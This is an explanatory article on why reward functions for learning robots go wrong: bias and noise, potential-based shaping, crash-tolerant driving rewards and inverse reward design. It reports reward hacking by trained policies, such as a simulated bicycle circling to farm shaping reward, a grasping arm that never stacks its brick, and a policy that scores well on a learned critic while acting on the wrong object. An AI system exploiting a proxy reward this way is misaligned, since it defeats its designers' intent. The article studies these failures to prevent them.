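# Why rewards for learning robots are hard to get right: misspecification, noise and hidden factors

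## How a robot learns from reward, and three ways the reward can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the behaviour that brought higher rewards. Robotics researchers use this method to teach arms to grasp and legged machines to walk, because it saves them from writing out the correct motor command for every moment. They still have to supply the reward, which may come from a formula, a sensor, a person pressing a button or another learned model. Any of these can be wrong, and the robot will still learn from the reward it receives.

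The *observed reward* is the number the learning algorithm receives. The *true reward* is the score that would rank behaviours the way the designers intend. The robot usually has no access to the true reward, and often nobody has managed to write it down. An observed reward that differs from the true one, for any reason, is a *corrupted reward*.

### Putting a cup on a shelf

A robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. Its program reads the joint angles and the cup's position, perhaps ten times a second. These readings make up the *state*, $s$. The program then chooses an *action*, $a$, such as a small turn of each joint. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action in each state. In most current robots it is a neural network, and training means adjusting the network's weights. One attempt, from the cup on the table to success or a time limit, is an *episode*.

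Each action brings a reward $r_t$, but the learner isn't after the largest next reward. It is after the largest *return*, the sum over the whole episode:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.61 if it arrives after 50 steps and 0.22 if it arrives after 150, so a quick arm scores better than a slow one.

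Some useful moves earn nothing at the time, like backing away from the shelf to get round a lamp. To give them credit, the learner keeps a *value function* $V(s)$, an estimate of the return that the robot can expect from state $s$ onwards under its present policy. The *temporal-difference update* corrects this estimate after every step:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[\,r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]$$

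The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 for "cup in the gripper" and 0.8 for "cup above the shelf", with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The arm moves from the first state to the second and receives a reward of 0. The bracket is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, so the estimate for "cup in the gripper" rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522. Many algorithms also use the bracket to adjust the policy, making the action more likely next time if the result is positive.

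If a faulty sensor reports a reward of 0.3 on that step, the estimate rises to 0.552 instead. The next time the arm reaches for the cup, the robot uses this inflated value to update its estimates for the states before the grasp, so the error spreads backwards. Later updates will correct the error if the fault happened once, but not if it happens every time.

### Where the number comes from

Unlike a video game, a robot's task doesn't come with a score. This hardly matters in simulation, because the programmer can read a cup's exact position from the simulator and write the success test in one line. For example, *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) counts a cup as grasped once its height reaches 0.20 metres, and adds only light penalties for fast joint movements and abrupt changes of action.

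On a real arm, the reward has to be computed from sensor readings, which Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, call "exceptionally difficult for all but the simplest tasks". Earlier laboratories had used motion capture, or a sensor on the door that the robot was supposed to open. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a classifier on images of the finished task to tell success from failure, and used its output as the reward. In a simulated task where a three-fingered hand repositions an object, learning took about 700,000 samples with the classifier, compared with about 200,000 with the exact reward, even though the program had access to the object's position.

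A person can also judge whether the robot has succeeded. In *BEE* (2026), a system for reinforcement learning on real robots, an operator presses a button when the charger is in the phone. The reward is 1 at that moment and 0 at every step before it.

A reward like this is *sparse*, and an untrained robot almost never earns it. Suppose random movement puts the cup on the shelf once in 100,000 attempts. At 30 seconds an attempt, the arm would need about five weeks of nonstop attempts to earn its first reward. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) reports the problem in a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack one it already held, but it never learned the whole sequence. It succeeded when the reward was changed to give 0.125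 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, with terms in between that varied smoothly with distance. Adding such intermediate rewards is called *reward shaping*.

A bare success signal can still work. The same simulated arm learned the full task from it in every run once episodes began at random points along the path of an already trained controller. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) lists many recent robot projects that rely on sparse outcome rewards alone. Whether such a reward is enough depends largely on how often the starting policy succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found this outside robotics, in models that solve puzzles by generating video. A bare success reward was enough for mazes, where the models already did fairly well, but gave them little to learn from on Sokoban, where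 they started near zero.

### Three sources of corruption

In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) name three ways a reward can be corrupted: the goal can be misspecified, the reward signal can contain randomness, and the reward can be correlated with outside factors that the robot does not know about. All three can occur in the cup task.

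**Misspecification.** The height test described above works for lifting, which is what its designers wanted. But if it is used as the reward for putting a cup on a shelf 0.20 metres above the table, the arm gets full reward for holding the cup in mid-air beside the shelf. In a real case of this kind, the Lego arm flipped the brick over because the formula for the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

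The reward can be wrong because of **randomness**. For example, a camera that measures the distance between the cup and the shelf is off by a centimetre or so in either direction, or a human teacher who scores the attempts sometimes forgets to score one.

**Hidden factors.** Glare from the afternoon sun distorts the camera image that the scoring program uses, so the same cup placement earns one reward at noon and another at four o'clock. The policy can't account for the difference because its only inputs are the joint angles and the cup's position.

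### Systematic error and noise

Whatever the cause, the observed reward $\tilde r$ splits into three parts:

$$\tilde r = r(s,a) + b(s,a) + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid s,a] = 0$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the true reward. The *systematic error* $b(s,a)$, also called *bias*, is the average error when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward noise* $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error, which by construction averages to zero for each state and action. Averaging over enough samples of the same state and action cancels the noise but leaves $b$ unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) formally model reward corruption and make the same distinction. They note that most learning methods allow for a noisy reward, but a corrupted reward may also be wrong on average.

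Misspecification belongs under $b$, but randomness doesn't always belong under $\varepsilon$, because noise in a measurement can become bias in the reward. Suppose the camera's error in measuring height is symmetrical, with a standard deviation of one centimetre, and the reward is 1 whenever the measured height passes 20 centimetres. If the arm holds the cup at 19 centimetres, the camera errs upwards by more than a centimetre about 16% of the time, so a failure earns 0.16 on average where it should earn 0. Downward errors can't make up for this, because the reward can't fall below 0. If the program checks at every step and ends the episode at the first pass, an arm that just waits at 19 centimetres for twenty steps has about a 97% chance of getting its success signal (assuming that the errors at different steps are independent), so the error in its reward is mostly bias.

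A hidden factor can contribute to either the average error $b$ or the noise. Suppose the true expected reward for placing the cup is 0.8 at the right end of the shelf and 0.7 at the left end, where it stands nearer the edge. Half the afternoons are sunny, and the policy has no information about the sun. If the camera's rating of every placement is 0.2 too high on sunny afternoons and 0.2 too low on dull ones, the errors average to zero at both ends and the sun only adds noise. But if the glare reaches only the left end, and adds 0.4 there when the sun is out, then $b$ is 0.2 for the left end and 0 for the right. The average observed reward is then 0.9 for the left end and 0.8 for the right, so the wrong end scores higher.

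Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen proved a general version of the harmless case in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If the robot cannot influence an outside factor, and the factor's contribution adds to the reward whatever the robot does, the best policy for the rest of the reward is also the best policy overall. The factor causes a different complication, and is called a *confounder*, when it also affects which actions get into the training data, for instance because a human operator avoids the left end in bright sun.

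### Does the error change the ranking?

Some systematic errors do no harm at all. A policy's expected return is the expected reward over the states and actions that it visits, a standard identity that *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses in its analysis of reward hacking (behaviour that scores highly on the observed reward and poorly on the true one). The parts of the reward therefore add up separately:

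$$\tilde J(\pi) = J(\pi) + B(\pi), \qquad B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

$\tilde J$ is the expected observed return and $J$ is the expected true return. The noise has dropped out, so a corrupted reward can change which policy has the highest expected return only through $B$. If $B$ doesn't change it, a learner that maximises the observed reward still moves towards the right behaviour, though perhaps slowly.

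If a reward signal drops to zero at random 30% of the time, the average reward falls to 0.7 of its true value, which is a systematic error by the definition above. But every policy's return shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same, as Romoff and colleagues point out.

Adding a constant to the reward can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. Suppose the arm gets an extra 0.02 at every step, and ignore discounting. If all episodes last 150 steps, every policy gains 3 and their ranking stays the same. If the episode ends when the cup is on the shelf, an arm that finishes at step 50 collects 1 for placing the cup and 1 from the constant, for a total of 2, while an arm that never places it collects 3 by the time limit. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* describes a similar problem. Under one reward design, the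 arm held its brick and never stacked it, because stacking would have cut off the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

The test also helps to tell a wrong reward from a failed search. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply raised the collision penalty in a button-pressing task. Domino, an algorithm for learning sets of diverse policies, ended up avoiding the button altogether, with returns near zero. This seems to have been a failed search rather than a reward that favored idleness, because policies that began training in a region of high reward did press the button under the heavier penalty and earned much higher returns.

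*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) sets a stricter standard. It calls a proxy reward "unhackable" if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. Such a proxy protects the robot at every stage of training, but very few proxies qualify. *Correlated Proxies* summarizes the result as requiring the proxy to match the true reward up to scaling. Checking only the top-ranked policy is more practical but too lenient, because training rarely reaches the best policy and errors in ranking the others can still do damage.

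A reward can score successes above failures and still teach a robot the wrong behaviour, so checking that order is not enough. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tuned a drawer-opening policy against Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also learned to act on the wrong object. Optimisation moves a policy towards any outcome that scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, and a wrong-object failure can score higher than those outcomes but lower than a success.

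### Bias, variance and the number of trials

Go back to the two ends of the shelf, with true averages of 0.8 on the right and 0.7 on the left, and let single rewards scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.5. The robot tries each end $N$ times and picks the end with the higher average. The *bias* of such an estimate is the gap between its long-run average and the true value. Its *variance* is the average squared distance from its own long-run average, here $0.25/N$. With normally distributed noise, the robot picks the left end, the worse one, this often:

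| Trials at each end | Noise only | Noise, plus a bias of 0.2 at the left end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39% | 61% |
| 100 | 8% | 92% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

If the reward is only noisy, averaging over more trials reduces the error. With the glare on the left end, the observed gap has the wrong sign, and more trials only reinforce the mistake. The mean squared error of the left-end estimate is the squared bias plus the variance, $0.04 + 0.25/N$. This is 0.1025 after four trials and 0.0406 after 400, and more trials can't bring it below 0.04.

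Trials take time and wear out hardware, so researchers put a lot of work into *variance reduction*, meaning any method that makes learning updates less scattered. Dietterich and colleagues show that $\mathrm{Var}/(\delta m^2)$ trials are enough to estimate a return to within a margin $m$, except with probability $\delta$. For a variance of 0.25, a margin of 0.05 and a 5% risk of missing it, that is 2,000 trials, and halving the variance halves the number. The remedy that Romoff and colleagues propose, a learned estimate of the average reward, aims to reduce the number of trials in this way. When the glare is on the left end, however, the robot also needs fewer trials to learn to go to the wrong end of the shelf.

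## Rewards written by hand: a bicycle that circled and cars that tolerated crashes

Reward shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward. In the standard example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*).

Balancing alone needed no shaping. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes a program whose only feedback was a penalty for falling over. At each step, it read the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars and how fast both were changing, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. After about 500 falls, on average, it could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

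A beginner falls constantly but rarely reaches a distant goal by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it, and the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function "actually rewarded" this behaviour.

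A made-up example shows why circling can earn more than reaching the goal. The goal is 1,000 metres from the start, and the bicycle earns 0.01 for every metre it moves closer, with no penalty for moving away and no discounting. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, its distance to the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres. It therefore gets 60 metres closer during half of each lap, earning 0.60, and loses nothing during the other half. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, while seventeen laps earn 10.2 and the bicycle can keep circling. Adding a bonus of 5 for arriving would only raise the break-even point to 25 laps.

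The error in this reward is all bias, so more training would only make the circles steadier.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

The obvious repair is to charge for every metre lost. Ng, Harada and Russell found the general form of this repair a year later. As Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, set it out, the designer picks a function $\phi(s)$, called a *potential*, which gives each state a number. Any function will do. The learner then receives an extra reward at every step from $s$ to $s'$:

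$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum of these extras collapses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it, so only the first and last terms remain. If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the sum is $-\phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the episode began. In the notation used earlier, the shaping term contributes the same $B(\pi)$ to every policy, so it can't change their ranking.

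The condition about the end of the episode is easy to overlook in code. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) includes it in its version of the theorem for fixed-length tasks. Without it, the term $\gamma^T\phi(s_T)$ stays in the return and rewards the robot according to the state it is in when time runs out.

Suppose the bicycle now has a potential of −0.01 times its distance from the goal in metres, still without discounting. It gains 0.60 on the inward half of the lap and loses 0.60 on the outward half, so the lap earns nothing. A bicycle that heads for the goal still gains 0.01 per metre, which is the guidance the designers wanted.

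With discounting, circling gains nothing, even though the shaping rewards for a lap can add up to a positive number. Suppose a lap starts and ends 1,000 metres from the goal, where the potential is −10, and takes 100 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. Since $0.99^{100}$ is about 0.366, the lap's shaping total is −3.66 + 10 = 6.34. But every policy that starts there collects 10 in shaping rewards altogether, so a policy that circles collects 6.34 of that during the lap and only 3.66 over the rest of the episode. Circling also delays the prize for arriving.

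Klassen's proof considers one decision at a time. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following some policy afterwards. Shaping with a potential $\phi$ changes this to $Q(s,a) - \phi(s)$. Since $\phi(s)$ is the same for every action in $s$, the differences between their values don't change. This holds for any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

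The construction would also help with the Lego arm, which kept holding its brick to collect more of the grasping reward. With a potential of 0.25 while the brick is in the gripper, 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.99$, the arm gets a one-time reward of 0.2475 for picking up the brick. Each further step of holding it gives a reward of $-0.0025$, so the arm no longer gains by standing still. Dropping the brick gives $-0.25$.

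The ideal potential is $V^*(s)$, the highest expected return that any policy can reach from state $s$. The best action in each state then has an expected shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the learner needs to look only one step ahead. Knowing $V^*$ would mean having already solved the task, but a rough estimate can work. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen presents, each move earns a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so a square ten moves from the goal gets a potential of −10/0.8, or −12.5.

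Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* traces several well-known shaping "bugs" to bonuses that lack this form. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extended the result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve a task's optimal policies.

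The guarantee covers only the added term, so it does not correct a flawed original reward. If the arm is rewarded for the cup's height, even a perfect potential only teaches it sooner to hold the cup in mid-air. The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning. A potential that peaks in a dead end does not change the best policy but makes it harder to find. Li and colleagues show that potentials estimated from another operator's records can mislead in this way.

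Because of the same cancellation, shaping adds the same constant to the total return of every whole episode from a given start, so it gives no guidance to a method that compares only those totals. Potentials help methods that update their estimates during the episode, such as temporal-difference methods.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and competing terms

The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* (Kober, Bagnell and Peters, 2013) gave the problem its own heading, the "curse of goal specification", alongside three better-known difficulties: the many dimensions of a robot's state, the cost of real-world trials and the inaccuracy of simulators. Kober and colleagues called the problem "often underestimated".

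Kober and colleagues give the example of a table tennis robot that is rewarded only when it wins a match, which is a sparse reward. Until the first win, every policy gets the same return, so the learner cannot rank them. Dense rewards, given at nearly every step, solve this problem but give the designer more chances to make mistakes. They also describe a robot that has to keep a ball bouncing on a racket. If its reward includes the distance between the ball and the desired top of the bounce, the robot can do fairly well by raising the racket with the ball resting on it.

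So a sparse reward is easier to get right but harder to learn from. Designers can sometimes keep the reward sparse by making success more frequent, as the changed starting points did for the Lego arm. They can also leave intermediate behaviour out of the reward and hope that it emerges. Farama's *Rewards*, a documentation page for a driving simulator, explains that the developers prefer not to reward a safe following distance directly, because a car should learn to keep one anyway when the vehicle in front might brake at any moment. This can only work if the penalty for a crash is large enough.

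Shaping theory doesn't determine how much weight each term in a reward should have. Kober and colleagues point out that a very hard shot in table tennis may win the point but damage the robot. The reward then needs one term for points and another for wear, and their weights determine how much wear is acceptable to win a point. A reward for driving needs many more terms, including progress, collisions, fuel, comfort, traffic law and the effects on everyone else in the street.

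### What crash rate would the reward accept?

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of them in detail. Thirteen of the 19 included shaping terms, such as bonuses for overtaking and penalties for leaving the centre of the lane. These terms are rules of thumb for driving well, and they have exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Of the ten papers studied in detail, eight used shaping terms, and none of the eight explicitly separated them from the true reward. The theorem of Ng and colleagues needs that separation because it shows how shaping can preserve the optimum of an explicitly specified base reward.

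Knox and colleagues then tested the weights without training anything. They calculated the return for three cases: the car reaches its destination, the car drives well until it crashes halfway, and the car stays parked. Almost anyone would rather leave a car parked than send it out to a certain crash. They could make this comparison for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

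The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. It adds 1 for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 if the car moves fully into the opposite lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecks the car. On a one-kilometre trip, the car that crashes halfway earns 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, and the parked car earns 0.

The two rewards that put the trips in the right order needed a finer test. Suppose a fraction $p$ of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway. At some value of $p$, driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

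$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

At that point the car completes $p/(1-p)$ full trips for each half-trip that ends in a crash, so it drives $p/(1-p) + 0.5$ trip lengths per crash. Any car that drives farther than this between crashes scores better than a parked one.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Success | Distance per crash at which driving matches parking |
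|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 0 | 501 | 1,003 | none: a crash on every trip still beats parking |
| Roundabout driving | −50 | 601.5 | 1,225 | none: a crash on every trip still beats parking |
| Crossing an intersection | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive (driving through crowds) | −120 | about −2,342 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

For the intersection, $p = (-1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 10.1)$, or about 0.835. That is roughly five successful crossings per crash, on a path of only 20 metres. (For LeTS-Drive, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, and so does the published answer of $p = 0.9617$.)

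Of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's tolerated the fewest crashes. Knox and colleagues compared it with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and found that a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still be acceptable under this reward. This implies that the drunk teenagers crash about once every 2,000 kilometres. For the CARLA reward to set the same standard on one-kilometre trips, the crash penalty would have to be about 2 million, because each successful trip earns about 1,000 and there would be about 2,000 of them for every crash.

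These figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but these details are far too small to close the gap. Knox and colleagues also left out discounting, although nearly all of the papers used it in training. Including it wouldn't fix the CARLA reward, because a parked car earns 0 whatever the discount factor, and the drive to the crash still earns about 160 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second.

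But the test doesn't show that these rewards caused crashes. Under the CARLA reward, a successful trip earns 1,003, about twice as much as the crash, so a car that can drive safely still earns the most by doing so. The reward becomes a problem when the car can't yet drive safely, or when it can save time by taking risks. Most of the eight papers with shaped rewards evaluated their trained cars by measures other than return, which makes it hard to tell whether a collision came from the reward or from unfinished learning.

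One practical argument for small crash penalties is that an untrained policy crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a penalty of 2 million, it will learn to stay parked, much as the button-pressing policies did under a heavier collision penalty. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but disagree that the true reward should be lenient. A designer can begin with a policy that already drives tolerably, or start the crash penalty low and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves. The low penalty is then temporary shaping, and the final stage of training uses the true reward.

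The weights got so far off because they were set by trial and error. All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a car, looked at the result and adjusted the terms until the driving seemed satisfactory. Language models can now run this loop too. Trial and error catches blatant failures such as endless circling, but it fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training, and a later user may change both. It also lets the learner's current weaknesses shape the definition of the task.

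Even a reward term with an obvious definition can go wrong. Suppose a taxi earns reward in proportion to the share of the route it completes. A service that always drops its passengers halfway then scores the same as one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels. Changing the weight on progress would not make the scores differ, because the problem is how the term measures progress.

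They suggest setting the weights by pricing every outcome in money. Some prices already exist, such as the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. A designer would still have to set others, such as the price of frightening a passenger.

### Deriving the terms and asking for the weights

Knox returned to the problem five years later in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026), which gives a procedure for writing the whole reward. The procedure turns a description of the task in ordinary language into a weighted sum in three steps, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

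The first step is meant to prevent reward hacking. The designer lists the task's objectives and keeps asking why each one matters until reaching an objective that matters for its own sake. For example, the reason to avoid traffic or construction is to save time. The designer then chooses a measure for each of these fundamental objectives, such as the trip's duration in seconds. A reward built this way should depend on the outcome and leave the method to the learner, so it would not include a bonus for overtaking.

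For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest measuring peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces a high peak, so this measure could penalise a manoeuvre that the designer wants. When one measure is easy to game, they advise using several different ones, so that scoring well on all of them requires something close to the intended behaviour.

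The second step removes redundancy. If a reward contains both a collision penalty and a charge for repairs, it counts the damage to the car twice. Shi and Knox draw a graph with an arrow from each measured quantity to those it affects, and assign a cost to measuring each one. The reward accounts for a quantity if it includes that quantity, or if it accounts for everything with an arrow into it. For example, if hard braking and fast cornering are the only causes of passenger discomfort in the graph, the designer can measure them with two cheap sensors and drop an expensive passenger survey. A standard network-flow algorithm finds the cheapest set of quantities that accounts for everything.

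The cost figures leave out two drawbacks of this saving. Braking and cornering are ways of driving rather than outcomes like discomfort, so the second step can bring back the kind of term the first step was meant to avoid. The graph also has to be right. If a hot cabin also makes passengers feel ill but the graph has no arrow for it, the reward doesn't account for heat.

In the third step, a person sets the weights by choosing between pairs of invented trips. This addresses the failure that the parked-car test exposed, a reward that ranks trips differently from the people it serves. Suppose the reward has two terms, time and money, and a minute is worth between nothing and $1.60. The first question is whether the person would pay $8 to save ten minutes, which shows whether a minute is worth at least or at most 80 cents to them. Each further question halves the remaining range, so five answers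 in all narrow it to a span of 5 cents. With more terms, each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

Shi and Knox report no experiments. Their method assumes that measurable stand-ins exist for every objective, that the designer knows the causal graph, that a weighted sum can express what people want and that the person's answers are reliable. A weighted sum has trouble with the taxi that stops halfway unless it includes a separate term for arrival.

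Relying on correct answers is risky because the method never includes a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, since some set of weights always fits all the answers. But suppose a minute is really worth 50 cents to the person, who misreads the first question and says yes. The range is now 80 cents to $1.60. The next four answers are correct, and each narrows the range to its lower half, so the procedure finishes with a value between 80 and 85 cents. This final range is as narrow as it would have been without the mistake, but it excludes the true value.

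## A reward used where it was never tested: the lava example and inverse reward design

Shi and Knox's procedure sets weights only for outcomes the designer has listed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) deals with an outcome that nobody listed. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to drive to a target across lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass, watches the robot do both, and sends it out into the world, where there is lava. The robot drives straight into the lava because Alice never expected any and so included no penalty for it.

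This is misspecification by omission. Testing misses it because the same person writes the reward and picks the tests, and overlooks the same things in both. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives a more everyday example. A shopper tunes a flight-buying program by penalising price, and then layovers, until it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wants. She also dislikes overnight flights, but forgets to penalise them because the program never wrongly picks one while she is tuning it. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

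Strong optimisation makes an omission worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a robot that divides limited resources among several things people value, under a reward that counts only some of them. If the allocation settles, everything the reward leaves out ends at its lowest possible level. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable system with a fixed reward for outcomes causes a catastrophe. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe and a system of suitably limited ability is still useful.

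### Why the tests leave the lava weight open

Suppose the reward for a route depends on how many squares of each terrain it crosses:

$$R = w_{\text{dirt}}\,n_{\text{dirt}} + w_{\text{grass}}\,n_{\text{grass}} + w_{\text{lava}}\,n_{\text{lava}}$$

On a map without lava, $n_{\text{lava}}$ is 0 for every route, so the last term disappears. The robot would have driven the same way with a lava weight of −100 or +100, and Alice would have been just as satisfied. If her code has a slot for lava and she left it at 0, the robot can't infer anything about what she wants from that 0. Testing on a thousand more maps of dirt and grass would show the balance between dirt and grass very precisely but provide no information about the lava weight.

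### From the written reward to a cautious route

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, gathered in a particular place. Call the written weights $\tilde w$, a candidate for the true weights $w$, and the training environment $\tilde M$. The robot first needs a *likelihood*, the probability that Alice would write $\tilde w$ if her true weights were $w$. The assumption is that she tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by her true standard, in the environment she has in front of her:

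$$P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average number of squares of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows $\tilde w$ in training, so $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is the true return of that behaviour. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The constant $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice might have written.

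Suppose the training map offers a route of six dirt squares and a route of four grass squares. Alice writes −1 for dirt, −3 for grass and 0 for lava, and the robot takes the dirt route because it totals −6 and the grass route −12. To keep $\tilde Z$ simple, assume that she could have written only two rewards, one leading the robot to each route, and that $\beta = 1$. If −1 and −3 are also her true weights, she picks the reward that leads to the dirt with probability $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-12})$, or about 0.998. If her true weight for grass is also −1, the grass route is worth −4 to her, and the probability drops to $e^{-6}/(e^{-6}+e^{-4})$, or about 0.12. Neither route crosses lava, so her true weight for lava doesn't affect either probability.

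Bayes' rule then combines this likelihood with a *prior*, the robot's belief before it saw the reward, to give the *posterior*, its belief afterwards:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w, \tilde M)\,P(w)$$

If the robot first gave the two views of grass equal odds, its estimate of the chance that Alice doesn't mind grass falls from 50% to about 11%. Its belief about lava doesn't change, assuming its prior doesn't link lava to the other terrains.

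Finally, the robot draws sample weights from the posterior and chooses the route with the best worst-case result across those samples. The new map has three routes: one crosses two squares of dirt and two of lava, another crosses two of dirt and three of grass, and the third crosses eight of dirt. In the table, dirt stays at −1 and grass at −3, and only the lava weight varies.

| Lava weight | Through the lava | Over the grass | Round by the dirt |
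|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as written) | −2 | −11 | −8 |
| Sample: +6 | 10 | −11 | −8 |
| Sample: +2 | 2 | −11 | −8 |
| Sample: 0 | −2 | −11 | −8 |
| Sample: −2 | −6 | −11 | −8 |
| Sample: −10 | −22 | −11 | −8 |
| Average of the samples | −3.6 | −11 | −8 |
| Worst of the samples | −22 | −11 | −8 |

If the robot plans with the written reward, it drives through the lava. Under the cautious rule, it goes around on the dirt, because that route's worst case, −8, is the best of the three. If it averaged the samples instead, it would still choose the lava route, which has the highest average at −3.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that, in general, maximising expected reward over the posterior is the same as planning with the average reward, which ignores the uncertainty.

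Worst cases are comparable only if the sampled rewards share a zero point. The example doesn't show this difficulty because the dirt route has the same value in every row. Suppose the first route earns 10 and the second 9 under sampled reward A, but they earn 1 and 2 under sampled reward B. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the cautious robot takes the second route. Adding 20 to both values under B leaves the second route better by 1 under B, but the worst cases become 10 and 9, so the robot switches to the first route.

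To fix the zero point, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract the value of a reference behaviour under each sampled reward. They tried several references, and the robot's average behaviour in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They also found it safer to use the lowest sampled reward at each step than to choose one worst sample for the whole route. The step-by-step method penalises a terrain if any sample gives it a low reward, whereas the whole-route method penalises every terrain on the route only if the same sample gives them all low rewards.

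### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. They counted how often the robot entered lava when it followed the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with cautious planning.

In the test of side effects, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava, but the training map had no lava. The literal robot drove through lava on its way to the target, while the cautious one mostly went around it.

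In the reward hacking test, the robot had two terrain sensors whose readings always matched in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. A robot whose written reward relied on the first sensor headed for the lava. The cautious robot also took into account rewards that put the same weights on the second sensor, because they would have worked just as well in training. It drove to the real target, where both readings matched.

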